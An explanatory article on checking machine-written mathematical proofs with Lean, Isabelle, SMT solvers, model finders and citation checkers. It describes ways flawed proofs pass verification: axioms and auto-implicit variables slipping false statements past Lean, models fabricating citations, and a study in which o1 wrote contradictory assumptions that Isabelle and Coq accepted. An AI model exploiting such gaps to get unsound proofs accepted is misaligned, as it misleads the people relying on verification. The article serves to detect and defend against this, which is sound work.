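
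In Lean, the difference shows in the keyword. An author who writes `def` must supply an expression made of existing names, and Lean records that the new name stands for that expression. Lean also rejects a recursive definition such as f(n) = f(n) + 1, which would imply 0 = 1, because the recursion never ends. With `axiom`, the author can assert the bad definition directly:

```
axiom tameIndex : ℕ → ℕ
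axiom tameIndex_spec (n : ℕ) : 2 * tameIndex n = n
```

Lean accepts both lines, and anyone who uses the second can prove 2 = 5.

Declaring Halvorsen's parity lemma as an axiom also gets it past the look-up. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), an audit of Lean problem sets, recommends forbidding axioms in problem files and in the files they import. The harm depends on what the axiom states. If the lemma includes the two parity hypotheses, it could be proved in Lean without the axiom. If it omits them, it is false, and the axiom contradicts ordinary arithmetic.

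### Undeclared names that become hidden variables

Lean sometimes accepts an unknown name instead of reporting an error. By default, it turns an unknown name in the statement of a theorem or definition into an extra variable if it can work out a type for it, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Headers and Signatures*. This feature, called auto-implicit, saves programmers from declaring variables whose role is obvious, but it also lets some misspellings through. In the manual's example, Lean takes `Asnwer`, a misspelling of the type `Answer`, to be an arbitrary type. The definition later fails with a confusing message about dot notation.

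Other cases produce no error about the missing name. On the Lean community's forum, Bailey (2023) described deleting the definition of a number called `bazqux`, after which Lean reported no error. The file contained the condition foobar(bazqux) = 1, where foobar is a function on the natural numbers. Lean treated the condition as foobar(x) = 1 for every natural number x, instead of only for `bazqux`. Cheung (2024), in *Baffling error*, had the same problem with ℕ, the symbol for the natural numbers, after forgetting to import Mathlib. Lean apparently treated ℕ as an arbitrary type in one line and reported an error about it only in the next.

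The feature does not make `tameIndex n` valid, because a hidden variable cannot be a function applied to an argument. Lean rejects the expression with the message "Function expected". A commit to Lean added a hint to this message that the name is unknown, often because of a typo or a missing import.

Lean can accept an undefined term if it is written as a bare symbol. Suppose the argument had treated the tame index as a fixed number and required n to be above it, with the hypothesis `tameIndex < n`. Lean would accept this and make `tameIndex` an arbitrary natural number. The theorem would then cover every n larger than some natural number, which means every positive n.

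Turning off `relaxedAutoImplicit` limits the feature to names made of a single character, optionally followed by digits. Turning off `autoImplicit` disables the feature entirely.

| Undeclared name | Default settings | `relaxedAutoImplicit` off | `autoImplicit` off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tameIndex n` in the statement | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| `tameIndex < n` in the statement | accepted | rejected | rejected |
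| `t < n` in the statement | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| `halvorsen_parity` in the proof | rejected | rejected | rejected |

Mathematicians mostly use single letters as symbols, so the middle setting gives little protection for mathematics. Auto-implicit does not hide invented lemmas cited in a proof, because it applies only to statements.

Mathlib turns the feature off for its own files, but other projects have to do so themselves, as users noted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), the record of the community's forum. Anyone who receives a file from a model can turn the feature off and recompile the file. The command `#check` also prints a statement with its hidden variables, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.18.0* (2025) describes editor hints that show where Lean added them. A program that records only whether a proof compiled will not detect these variables.

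### Expressions that have a value only in Lean

In ordinary mathematics 1/0 is undefined, but in Lean it equals 0. Lean functions return a value for every input of the right type, so they need a conventional value where mathematicians leave the function undefined. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list 2/0 = 0, √−1 = 0 for the real square root, and 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers. Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, also gives 0 an empty set of divisors, although every number divides 0. If `tameIndex` counts divisors, then 0 is the only natural number with a tame index below 1, and only because of this convention.

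These conventions are legitimate definitions, so they cause no contradictions, but they change what statements mean. The equation (a − b) + b = a holds for all integers, but in Lean it fails for the natural numbers a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. A false claim can also become true. No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 in ordinary mathematics, but in Lean x = 0 does. An expression that a careful referee would call undefined therefore passes both the name check and the type check.

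Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for such expressions, and found natural-number subtractions that had changed the meaning of problems in two of the five benchmarks they audited. When a program reaches a division, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator is not zero, and issues a warning if it fails. Some warnings are false alarms, for example when a variable's type already restricts it to positive numbers in a form that the program does not recognise. The researchers therefore had a language model read the surrounding code and filter the warnings.

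### Definitions that mean something else

The divisor-count definition of the tame index passes all these checks, although it is probably not what the author meant.

If the library already contains a concept, a model's definition of it can be checked by trying to prove it equivalent to the library's, and a failed attempt can expose a wrong definition. In topology, for example, a perfect set is a closed set without isolated points. When researchers built ProofNet, a collection of textbook problems in Lean, Mathlib did not define perfect sets, so they wrote their own definition using cluster points. A later version of ProofNet uses Mathlib's predicate, `Perfect`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that mathematicians would switch freely between the two definitions, but in Lean someone must first prove them equivalent.

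A new concept can't be checked by comparison, but a reader can still try its definition on small cases. If tame index is defined as the number of divisors, then 1 has tame index 1, 2 has tame index 2 and 6 has tame index 4, which should make the reader suspicious of the hypothesis "tame index below 1".

Models also misdefine established terms in prose. One AI proof about von Neumann algebras, in First Proof's second batch, gave a definition of "boundary piece" that referees called "incorrect and imprecise", according to the summary of their reports in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. A search for missing definitions would not flag this proof, because it does define the term. Readers who know the term may also miss the error if they assume the standard meaning and skip the definition.

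### Undefined terms in prose

Some tools pair each symbol in a paper with the words that define it. A program extracts the symbols, and a language model trained on labelled sentences marks the phrases that introduce them, such as "let n be a positive integer". A symbol that the tool can't pair with a definition may be undefined. Researchers built these tools largely as reading aids that display a definition when the reader clicks on a symbol. If used to detect errors, they would wrongly flag π and other notation that authors rarely define. They may also overlook terms such as "tame index", because technical terms made of ordinary words are harder to recognise than symbols.

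A controlled natural language restricts what an author can write. Naproche, a proof checker distributed with Isabelle, reads mathematical text in a subset of English with a fixed grammar. Authors must introduce each technical word and symbol before they use it, so Naproche could not parse a sentence about the tame index. It also checks whether a function is defined for its arguments. If the text defines x/y only for nonzero y, Naproche tries to prove that y is nonzero wherever a quotient appears, so it would reject 1/0, which Lean would accept. Language models normally write unrestricted prose, which somebody must first translate into Naproche's English. A model doing the translation could silently add the missing definition.

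A language model instructed to act as a referee can check any text for undefined terms. One prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization* tells the model to list every nontrivial term in the main result and its proof, then find each term's definition in the paper or quote one from a credible source on the web. Consistent and unambiguous usage also counts as a definition. If one coherent reading makes every use of a term correct, the model should adopt it. It should report an undefined or ambiguous term only if a step that the proof needs fails under every reasonable reading, and it must name that step.

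Under this rule, the software would not report the tame index, because no step of the made-up argument uses the hypothesis about it. The divisibility by 4 follows from the parity hypotheses alone. This omission is defensible, because the proof works whatever the term means, and the author could delete the hypothesis and get a stronger theorem. But a reader of the theorem as written still can't tell which numbers it covers.

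The rule reduces false alarms by tolerating some vagueness. For competition problems, the same researchers used a stricter prompt, which tells the model to reject a proof that uses a term with different meanings in different places rather than resolve the ambiguity itself. The lenient rule suits research papers better because they often leave standard terms undefined. It also makes the model's task harder, because the model has to consider every reasonable reading before it can report anything.

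*Pseudo-Formalization* gives precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors that the checker reports) for its referees, but these figures combine errors of every kind. A checker could score well on both and still miss most undefined terms. A more direct test would be to delete definitions from sound proofs and count how many of the deletions the checker detects.

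### Checking citations

For cited results, the research prompt in *Pseudo-Formalization* tells the model to retrieve the exact statement of each result and check its hypotheses one at a time. If the model cannot confirm all of them, it must report an error, whereas it is told to give unclear terms the benefit of the doubt. Treating citations more strictly makes sense because using a lemma does not show that it is true, while the way a term is used may make its meaning clear.

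*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that builds citation checking into the writing of proofs. Some of its language-model agents write proofs of research problems, and others check them. The researchers report that during development, without a dedicated citation check, "a high percentage" of citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in research-level proofs were faulty, but they give no figure. The models made up theorem statements and web addresses, credited results to the wrong authors, and cited real sources that did not contain the claim.

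QED requires the agent that writes the proof to give the exact statement of each cited result, its title, authors and location, and an argument that its conditions hold. A separate agent, which sees the proof but not the reasoning that led to it, then checks that:

1. the link to the source works
2. the title and authors match
3. the statement appears at the cited location
4. the wording in the proof matches the source word for word
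5. the proof applies the result correctly, with all of its conditions satisfied

A citation of Halvorsen's parity lemma would fail the first check if the model made up a link, and the third if it linked to a real paper on parity. The ChatGPT proof that credited Michael Sadowsky with a smoother Möbius band than he constructed would pass the first two, since Sadowsky's paper exists, but should fail a later one. Lean does something similar mechanically when it looks up a lemma's name and checks its type. In QED, a language model has to find the source, read it and judge whether the conditions hold, and it can make mistakes at each step.

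QED checks the logic step by step only after the proof has passed the citation check and the other structural checks. One of these structural checks covers premises that have no citation. The proof must break its main claim into a tree of smaller claims, and the checker looks for branches that nothing supports. The conditions of each cited theorem must also appear in the tree as separate claims. This should expose some unsupported premises that a citation check alone cannot detect.

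An and colleagues tested parts of the design by removing them on two probability problems that the full system had solved. Without the required citation format, the proofs cited theorems vaguely, and some attempts misstated a theorem so badly that it no longer applied. Without the separate citation check, one attempt based a key step on a theorem that appeared only in unpublished research notes. That theorem may well be true, but readers had no way to check it. Two problems are too few to estimate how often either part matters.

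The closest thing to an error rate is for QED's whole checker, not its citation checks alone. In runs with GPT-5.5, QED wrote 214 candidate proofs across 18 research projects, and its checker accepted 17. Experts in the relevant fields judged all 17 correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if each accepted proof independently had a one in ten chance of being flawed, all 17 would be sound about one time in six. The researchers do not report how many of the 197 rejected proofs were sound, or how many were rejected because of a citation.

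QED also includes a standalone checker for existing proofs. An and colleagues say it checks the match between proof and problem, completeness, structure, rigour and the logic of each step. They do not list citation checking, so users may have to trace the sources themselves.

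## How can software detect a contradiction?

Software can check statements for a contradiction in two ways. It can derive consequences from them until it reaches an impossibility, or it can try to build a case in which they all hold, which would show that they are compatible. One method may run forever on a problem that the other solves immediately, so people often run both with a time limit.

### Deriving a contradiction

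Many provers for first-order logic use resolution, a rule for combining "or" statements. The rule derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not-A or C", because B must hold if A is false and C must hold if A is true. The prover rewrites all the statements in this form and applies the rule repeatedly. If it derives an "or" statement with no options left, the original statements contradict each other.

In the made-up argument, let P be "n is even" and Q be "n+1 is even", and add the known fact "not-P or not-Q". Resolving P with this fact gives not-Q. Resolving not-Q with Q leaves nothing, which shows that the three statements contradict each other.

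A SAT solver checks whether statements built from simple true-or-false claims can all be true together. It tries a value for one claim, works out what follows, and goes back to try another value if it reaches a conflict. Given P, Q and "not-P or not-Q", it has to make P and Q true, which makes the third statement false, so it reports that no assignment works. Without the third statement it would find no conflict, because nothing else connects the letters P and Q.

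An SMT solver doesn't need that extra fact, because it combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular areas such as arithmetic. It can work directly with n = 2a and n + 1 = 2b, where a and b are integers. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives:

1. 2b − 2a = 1
2. 2(b − a) = 1

The left side is a multiple of 2 and the right side is not, so no such integers exist. The conflict depends on declaring a and b as integers. If they could be any real numbers, a = 1 and b = 3/2 would work for n = 2.

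The proof assistant Isabelle has a tool called Sledgehammer that sends a problem, with a few hundred library facts that look relevant, to several resolution provers and SMT solvers at once. Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow report in *Automatic Proof and Disproof in Isabelle/HOL* that three resolution provers running together for five seconds solve as many problems as one prover running for two minutes. Isabelle then checks the proof by reconstructing it through its own kernel. The usual reconstruction method times out on about 4% of resolution proofs, but the check is worth having because an earlier version of Sledgehammer left out so much type information that a prover could derive results that did not follow in Isabelle.

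### Finding the statements that conflict

If a theorem has many hypotheses, its author needs to know which ones clash. SMT solvers can return an "unsat core", a subset of the statements that is already contradictory. In the solvers' common input language, the parity hypotheses look like this:

```
(set-option :produce-unsat-cores true)
(declare-const n Int)
(declare-const a Int)
(declare-const b Int)
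(assert (! (> n 0) :named hpos))
(assert (! (= n (* 2 a)) :named h1))
(assert (! (= (+ n 1) (* 2 b)) :named h2))
(check-sat)
(get-unsat-core)
```

The answer is `unsat`, and the smallest core is `h1` and `h2`. The hypothesis that n is positive plays no part in the conflict.

Solvers don't always return the smallest core. A user can shrink one simply by removing a statement and running the solver again, putting the statement back only if the contradiction disappears. Sledgehammer does the same with the facts used in a proof, either one at a time or by repeatedly halving the list. The parity core can't shrink further, because n = 2 satisfies `h1` and n = 1 satisfies `h2`.

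A set of hypotheses can contain more than one conflict. For example, if the tame index is the number of positive divisors, the hypothesis that it is below 1 conflicts with `hpos`. A solver that returns `h1` and `h2` does not reveal this second conflict. An author who then deletes `h2` still has a vacuous theorem, and so has to repeat the check after every repair.

### Building a case in which everything holds

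A finite model finder looks for a small world in which all the statements are true. It tries worlds with one element, then two, then three, and so on. Some programs, such as Mace4, search the possible worlds of each size directly. Others, such as Paradox and Kodkod, translate the search for each size into a problem for a SAT solver.

Three statements from the first section together have only infinite models: every number has a next number, no two numbers have the same next number, and 0 is not the next number after any number. In a world containing just 0 and 1, the next number can never be 0, so it must be 1 for both, which breaks the second statement. A model finder fails in the same way at every finite size and never gets an answer. If we drop the third statement, it immediately finds a world in which 0 is its own next number.

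Nitpick, Isabelle's model finder, builds on Kodkod and handles infinite types by checking only a finite part of them. It might keep the numbers from 0 to 49 and treat everything larger as undefined, so a statement can be true, false or unknown. *Picking Nits* (Blanchette, 2025), a user's guide to Nitpick, tests it on the claim that there is a number n for which n and n+1 are both even. Nitpick finds no such n among the first 50 numbers but can't rule out a larger one, so it reports only a "potentially spurious" counterexample. When the guide restricts the claim to n ≤ 49, Nitpick refutes it. An SMT solver settles the unrestricted claim with the subtraction above.

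Testing is simpler still. Isabelle's Quickcheck turns a conjecture into a program and evaluates it on many values, up to millions within seconds. Random values can miss obvious errors, as in Blanchette, Bulwahn and Nipkow's example about joining two lists, xs and ys. The conjecture should say that the element at position length(xs) + n of the joined list is the element at position n of ys, but a typo replaces the final ys with xs. Random testing usually misses the error even after hundreds of tries, because most random values of n give a position past the end of the list. Trying all small values in order finds it immediately, and the developers made this the default.

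Neither kind of testing can find a counterexample when the hypotheses contradict each other. In the parity theorem, every value of n violates at least one hypothesis, so Quickcheck never tests the conclusion. A warning that no test satisfied the hypotheses would help, though it could also mean that suitable values are rare.

### What each result proves

| Search | Result | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
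| Derivation | contradiction found | the statements are inconsistent |
| Derivation | search finishes without one | the statements are consistent, if the method is complete for this kind of problem |
| Derivation | time runs out | nothing |
| Model finding | model found | the statements are consistent |
| Model finding | no model up to a given size | any model is larger |
| Model finding | time runs out | nothing beyond the sizes already covered |

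These results are only as reliable as the program and the translation it uses. Lohner, an Isabelle user, reported that Nitpick gave a counterexample labelled "genuine" to a lemma that Isabelle proves easily.

For whole-number equations without multiplication of variables, a complete solver that finishes without finding a conflict has proved that a solution exists. A solver that stops after 30 seconds has not settled whether one exists, because it may have been one step from a contradiction, or there may be a solution far outside the range it searched. For example, the equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 has integer solutions, so a theorem that assumes it is not vacuous. But the first known solution, which mathematicians found in 2019, uses three 17-digit numbers, so a search through small values would have missed it.

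A model finder can complete its search and still miss a simple counterexample. Blanchette's guide to the model finder Nitpick gives the example of the claim that every property P holds of the function that adds 1. This is false, since P could be a property that nothing has. Nitpick finds no counterexample because it searches finite sets of numbers, and the largest number in such a set has no successor within it, so the function is never fully defined.

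### Checking a theorem for vacuity and counterexamples

To test whether a theorem is vacuous, a program replaces its conclusion with `False`, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof, and tries to prove the result. For the parity theorem, Lean needs only a few lines:

```
example (n : ℕ) (hpos : 0 < n) (h1 : Even n) (h2 : Even (n + 1)) : False := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := h2
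  omega
```

The two `obtain` lines extract the equations n = a + a and n + 1 = b + b. The `omega` tactic, which handles arithmetic that doesn't multiply variables together, derives the contradiction. The kernel then checks the proof.

The counterexample check tries to prove the theorem's negation, usually by finding values that satisfy the hypotheses but not the conclusion. It can't flag the parity theorem, which is useless but true. The claim "4 divides n²+n for every positive n" passes the vacuity check because its hypothesis can be satisfied, but the counterexample n = 1 disproves it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran both checks on published Lean benchmarks, and the counterexample check produced 79 findings.

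Sledgehammer also has a version of the counterexample check. *Two new experimental features in Sledgehammer* (Blanchette, 2023) uses the claim x − y + y = x for natural numbers, which is false in Isabelle, as in Lean, when y is larger than x. Sledgehammer assumes the claim alongside the library's facts and tries to derive a contradiction. The prover Vampire finds one and lists three library facts that conflict with the claim. Blanchette doubts that users will learn much from the list, but the warning alone can save them from trying to prove something false. According to Isabelle's release notes, this mode now runs by default.

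Dropping a hypothesis and looking for a countermodel is a different test, which checks whether the theorem needs that hypothesis. The parity theorem fails at n = 2 without "n+1 is even", because 2² + 2 = 6, and at n = 1 without "n is even", because 1² + 1 = 2. Each countermodel must break the dropped hypothesis, because one that satisfied it would contradict the original theorem (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Disprove*).

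In an ordinary theorem, such countermodels are reassuring because they show that each hypothesis is necessary. Here the two parity hypotheses contradict each other, yet both pass this test. A system that checks only whether each hypothesis is necessary would therefore approve the theorem.

### How often the searches succeed

The most direct comparison of Isabelle's tools is in Blanchette's *Nitpick*, a system description from around 2010. Blanchette randomly altered formulas from 12 Isabelle theories, which made most of them false. Each tool had 10 seconds for each of the 2,400 formulas. The totals below add up Blanchette's counts for the 12 theories.

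| Tool | Method | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|
| Nitpick | model finding with Kodkod | 1,243 (52%) |
| Refute | an older model finder | 543 (23%) |
| Quickcheck | random testing | 368 (15%) |

Some altered formulas were still true, so the tools detected a somewhat higher share of the false formulas than these percentages show. According to Blanchette, more time would have changed little, since most counterexamples appeared within a few seconds. The subject mattered much more, as Nitpick disproved 157 of 200 formulas about maps between sets but only 12 of 200 about ordinals, which are infinite counting numbers. In one theory, on Maclaurin series, Quickcheck disproved 43 formulas and Nitpick 26. Quickcheck's figure is especially out of date because it can now test exhaustively and generate values that satisfy the hypotheses. Nitpick now has a default limit of 30 seconds and tries sizes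 up to 10.

Blanchette also ran Nitpick on 2,729 formulas from TPTP, a standard collection of problems for provers. Most were theorems, so the 293 it disproved are a poor measure of its detection rate. Other provers had supposedly proved five of those 293. Tracing the disagreements uncovered three bugs in those provers, and one of the provers exposed a bug in Nitpick. Running a prover and a model finder on the same statement can therefore reveal bugs in either program.

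Li and colleagues replaced the model finder with a pair of small language models. One proposes a counterexample in prose, and the other writes a Lean proof that it works. To get training problems, the researchers dropped hypotheses from about 322,000 theorems, which gave 575,000 candidates. Some of these have no counterexample because the dropped hypothesis was not needed. On 1,058 textbook problems that ask for a counterexample, the trained pair solved 222 on the first attempt and 302 within nine attempts. The best system without this training, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 127 on the first attempt and 224 within nine.

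The trained pair did worse on 3,000 faulty Lean translations of correct theorems, disproving 174 at the first attempt and 313 within nine attempts. Li and colleagues give counts instead of rates because their test sets contain errors, so some of the remaining statements may have no counterexample. Lean checks any disproof such a system finds, but a failure to find one is only weak evidence that the statement is true.

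### Why Lean has fewer model finders

Lean's logic, dependent type theory, allows types to depend on values. A programmer can define a separate type of lists for every length, and the type of a matrix multiplication function can require that the matrices' dimensions match. This makes many errors easy to catch, but it also makes finite model finders harder to use, because they need a fixed set of types with a few elements in each. Dependent type theory allows infinitely many types, and some of their elements contain proofs.

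*Extending Nunchaku to Dependent Type Theory* (Cruanes and Blanchette, 2016) proposes a translation for Nunchaku, a successor to Nitpick meant to work with several proof assistants. The translation replaces "a list of length n" with an ordinary list and a separate condition that its length is n. It treats algebraic structures similarly. For example, a monoid is a set with an operation that obeys certain laws, and dependently typed systems usually package it with proofs of those laws. The translation keeps the operation, drops the proofs and adds the laws as conditions that any model must satisfy. It does not cover every definition that the type theory allows.

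Several groups have tried to connect model finders to proof assistants. *Research Internship Report* describes an early link between Nunchaku and Lean, useful for checking that a goal is worth trying to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a more recent link, Chako, but found that current model finders can't detect many defects in benchmarks. Nunchaku's project page lists its plugin for Coq (now called Rocq) as "not-working".

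In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) asked the Lean community for a tool like Nitpick. Respondents named only one dedicated tool, SlimCheck, which tests statements on random values. Its developers later turned it into a separate package called Plausible. SlimCheck worked only for properties that Lean had a procedure to decide, which excludes much of mathematics. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard hoped that it would one day disprove claims in topology by trying random spaces with three points. Other Lean tools cover narrower areas. When `omega` can't prove an arithmetic goal, it suggests values that might be a counterexample, although they may break a condition it can't interpret. LeanSAT does the same for true-or-false formulas and fixed-length strings of bits.

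Tools that derive contradictions are easier to add to Lean, because the kernel can check a derivation from any source. *Lean-auto* (2025) describes an interface that translates Lean goals for outside provers. These provers can run the vacuity check by trying to derive `False` from the hypotheses.

### Contradictory axioms

A false result stored in a library does as much harm as a false axiom. *Case study* (2026), an experiment in which Claude wrote proofs for a small proof checker called LPTP, notes that checked lemmas can be added to the library safely, but that a single false one would make any statement provable.

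Some false assumptions enter a proof as placeholders. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), a language model wrote a long Rocq proof and left two steps unproved until the end, each marked "admit". Both steps depended on the false assumption that certain variables could never coincide. The model diagnosed the problem and repaired the proof. If the researchers had treated the two gaps as routine details, the rest of the proof would have depended on a false claim. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend Lean's `proof_wanted` command for unproved benchmark problems because it states a theorem without letting later proofs use it.

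Nitpick can check whether a set of axioms is consistent before anyone uses them. The user states `False` as a lemma and asks for a counterexample. `False` fails in every model, so any model of the axioms is a counterexample, and finding one shows that the axioms are consistent. According to Blanchette's guide, failure to find one is only a sign that the axioms might conflict. Many consistent axiom systems have no finite models.

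Provers sometimes find contradictions by accident. According to Isabelle's Sledgehammer manual, a prover may find the background facts inconsistent regardless of the goal. This happened to Hayes with a simple lemma about ordered sets. Four provers led to a one-line proof, but Vampire derived `False`. Sledgehammer's message listed two possible causes: inconsistent axioms (including placeholders) or a bug in Sledgehammer itself. Replaying the derivation through the kernel can distinguish between them, because the replay would fail if the derivation depended on a translation bug.

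### Assumptions written by AI

Gandolfi, in *How LLMs could Fool a Proof Checker*, studied contradictory assumptions in elementary probability. Such contradictions are easy to write by accident. For example, if event A has probability 0.7, event B has probability 0.6, and both happen with probability 0.2, then at least one happens with probability 0.7 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.1, which is impossible. Any two of the three assumptions are compatible, so checking them in pairs would miss the contradiction.

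Gandolfi gave eight contradictory examples to the proof assistants Isabelle and Coq and to o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Isabelle and Coq flagged none of the contradictions when they only had to check a submitted proof. o1 had written one of the examples. Of the other seven, it flagged three without a hint, missed three and gave mixed results on one. It did better when Gandolfi raised the possibility of a contradiction. On request, o1 also wrote contradictory assumptions and proofs of two opposite conclusions, and Isabelle and Coq accepted both proofs.

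Gandolfi proposes keeping people in charge of the assumptions for as long as possible, using several proof assistants with different foundations, and running automatic consistency checks. Using several proof assistants had only moderate success in the examples. This is unsurprising, because anything follows from contradictory premises in each of them, despite their different foundations. A second system helps only if its automation happens to find the contradiction. Coq's automation found one in four of the eight examples when run to search for one, and Isabelle's found none.

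The third proposal worked much better. Gandolfi translated the probability assumptions into polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers, which have a solution exactly when the assumptions are consistent. There is a procedure that always determines whether such a solution exists. Mathematica found the contradiction in each of seven examples within 44 milliseconds. It had not solved the eighth, which has five basic events, after about 17 minutes, but it took 1.2 milliseconds once Gandolfi had rewritten the problem with fewer variables. A procedure that is guaranteed to finish can therefore be too slow to be of much use until someone simplifies the problem.

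### Contradictions in the middle of a proof

Contradictory assumptions can be legitimate in a proof. A proof by cases may include impossible cases, which the prover closes by deriving a contradiction. For example, if n is assumed to be positive, the case n = 0 contradicts that assumption and can be closed at once. The contradiction arises only within that case, so it doesn't show that the theorem's own hypotheses are inconsistent.

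An AI prover can mistake contradictory hypotheses for a dead end. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, built a prover for Rocq that pauses after certain tactics and asks a language model whether the remaining goals are provable. If the answer is no, the prover goes back and tries something else. This is useful when a badly chosen lemma leaves a false goal such as a < a. But the model's instructions also include an example labeled unprovable, with the hypotheses n = 0 and n = 1 and the goal n + 1 = 2. This goal has a very short proof, because the hypotheses contradict each other and anything follows from a contradiction. The instructions also state that no valid proof could reach such a state, although any proof with an impossible case does.

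The mistake could make the prover abandon a correct case split. At the start of each round, the prover runs CoqHammer, an automatic tool with a 25-second limit, which could probably close a goal this simple. But the language model's check comes earlier, so the prover may discard the goal before running CoqHammer on it.

The prover still proved more theorems with the check than without it, 138 of 200 sampled theorems compared with 128. The check also looks for badly chosen inductions, and Sun and colleagues don't separate the effects of its two parts or count how many contradictory states the model rejected. A safer design would first try to derive `False` from the hypotheses. If that succeeds inside a case, the case is finished. If `False` follows from the theorem's original hypotheses, the prover should report that the theorem is vacuous instead of counting it as proved.

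## Can a logic solver check a model's reasoning step by step?

A solver can check each step of an argument once the step and the statements it relies on have been translated into logic. In the systems described here, language models do the translation. A step that fails the check may be unsound, badly translated, or missing a premise that everyone takes for granted.

### The pipeline

The usual pipeline has four stages:

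1. A program or a language model splits the reasoning into steps.
2. It records which premises and earlier steps each step may use.
3. A language model translates the premises and steps into logic.
4. A solver tests the step against the statements it may use, and then tests the step's negation against them.

| Statements plus the step | Statements plus its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| consistent | contradictory | entailed: the step must be true |
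| contradictory | consistent | contradicted: the step must be false |
| consistent | consistent | undetermined |
| contradictory | contradictory | the statements already contradict each other |

Here is a made-up argument with three steps:

> Let n be an even integer. (1) Then n+2 is even. (2) So n+2 is a multiple of 4. (3) Therefore n is not a multiple of 4.

The premise that n is even becomes n = 2a, where a is an integer. Step 1 becomes "n+2 = 2b for some integer b". Its negation contradicts the premise, because b = a+1 always works, so step 1 is entailed. Step 2, which claims that n+2 is a multiple of 4, is undetermined because it is true when n = 2 but false when n = 4. If step 2 had been "n+2 is odd", the solver would have found that it contradicts the premise.

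Whether step 3 passes depends on which statements the checker can use. Step 3 follows from step 2, because if n + 2 = 4c, then n = 4c − 2, which is never a multiple of 4. The premise alone neither proves nor refutes step 3, as n = 2 and n = 4 again show. A checker that lets steps build on earlier ones therefore reports only the error at step 2, while one that uses only the original premises also flags step 3 and leaves the user to work out which error came first.

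The program also has to mark temporary assumptions, such as "suppose n is odd" in a proof by contradiction, or the solver will report a contradiction in a sound proof.

In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write their reasoning as programs for an SMT solver from the start, and to repair those programs in response to the solver's output. They warn that a program can run successfully without meaning the same as the original problem.

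### Bad reasoning behind correct answers

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, built a system called MATP to find faulty reasoning, including reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. Each task gives a list of premises and a conclusion that the premises either imply or contradict. The tasks came from three collections:

- 384 from ProntoQA-OOD, which uses invented words, as in "every lorpus is a numpus"
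- 344 from ProofWriter, which has small sets of made-up facts and rules
- 355 from FOLIO, which people wrote in more natural English about real-world subjects

Ten models, from GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-R1, answered every task and explained their reasoning, giving 10,830 answers in total. GPT-4o then translated the premises, the conclusion and the reasoning into first-order logic. The prover Vampire used only the original premises to label each step true, false or unknown.

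MATP next collects the true steps that add something new and tests whether they are enough to prove the right answer. This exposes reasoning that is correct but beside the point. Asked about the claim that Fiona is not big, for example, GPT-3.5 proved that Anne is big. Correct answers fall into four groups:

| | True steps prove the answer | True steps do not prove it |
|---|---|---|
| All steps true | sound reasoning | incomplete or irrelevant reasoning |
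| Some steps false or unknown | sound once the bad steps are removed | possibly a lucky guess |

The test for irrelevance is lenient, because a true but irrelevant step does not count against an answer if the other steps are sufficient. As the algorithm is written, a model could pass by stating the right conclusion with no reasoning, because the premises imply the conclusion and the conclusion implies itself.

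Three of the researchers labelled the steps of 600 answers by hand to measure how well MATP labels individual steps. The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall for each of the three labels and then average the results.

| Detector | ProntoQA-OOD | ProofWriter | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATP | 94.3 | 91.2 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 47.8 | 49.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | 61.3 | 42.4 | 37.6 |

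The judges often rejected correct steps that skipped intermediate reasoning, and they confused "false" with "unknown". Both judges are old models, so the gap may not hold for newer ones. The gap also shrank when the task was to sort whole arguments into the four groups. Zheng and colleagues took 200 ProntoQA-OOD arguments and damaged most of them by inserting a false step, removing key steps, or both. MATP classified 99% correctly, DeepSeek-R1 90% and GPT-4o 81%.

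MATP also relied on an answer key, which someone checking a new argument would not have. If Vampire's verdict on the conclusion disagrees with the key, MATP discards the translation and tries again, up to three attempts in all. It still failed on 31.9% of the FOLIO cases, compared with about 1% in the other two collections. In about 4% of the FOLIO cases, Vampire could not run the translation, which anyone would notice. In another 28%, the translation ran but the verdict disagreed with the key, though in a few of these the key was wrong. Without a key, a user would have accepted those verdicts.

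On ProntoQA-OOD, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was fully sound in more than 96% of the answers that MATP could process. Weaker general models, such as the small version of Llama 3.1, often gave the right answer without a valid proof, so counting right answers would have hidden most of the difference between them and DeepSeek-R1.

### Steps written as Lean statements

*Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses Lean to check solutions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o translates each step into a Lean statement, and the prover DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tries up to 16 times to prove it. In one problem, n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and a step replaces (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) with 4·6·1. The Lean statement for this step is that if n leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, then the two products leave the same remainder when divided by 7.

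Each step ends in one of four states. The counts below are for 43,652 steps from Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 competition problems. The last column gives the share of steps in each state that came from solutions with the right final answer.

| State | Steps | Share of all steps | From solutions with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 25,017 | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Translated but not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% | 40.4% |
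| Translation failed | 2,794 | 6.4% | 48.9% |
| No check needed, in GPT-4o's judgement | 10,049 | 23.0% | 43.7% |

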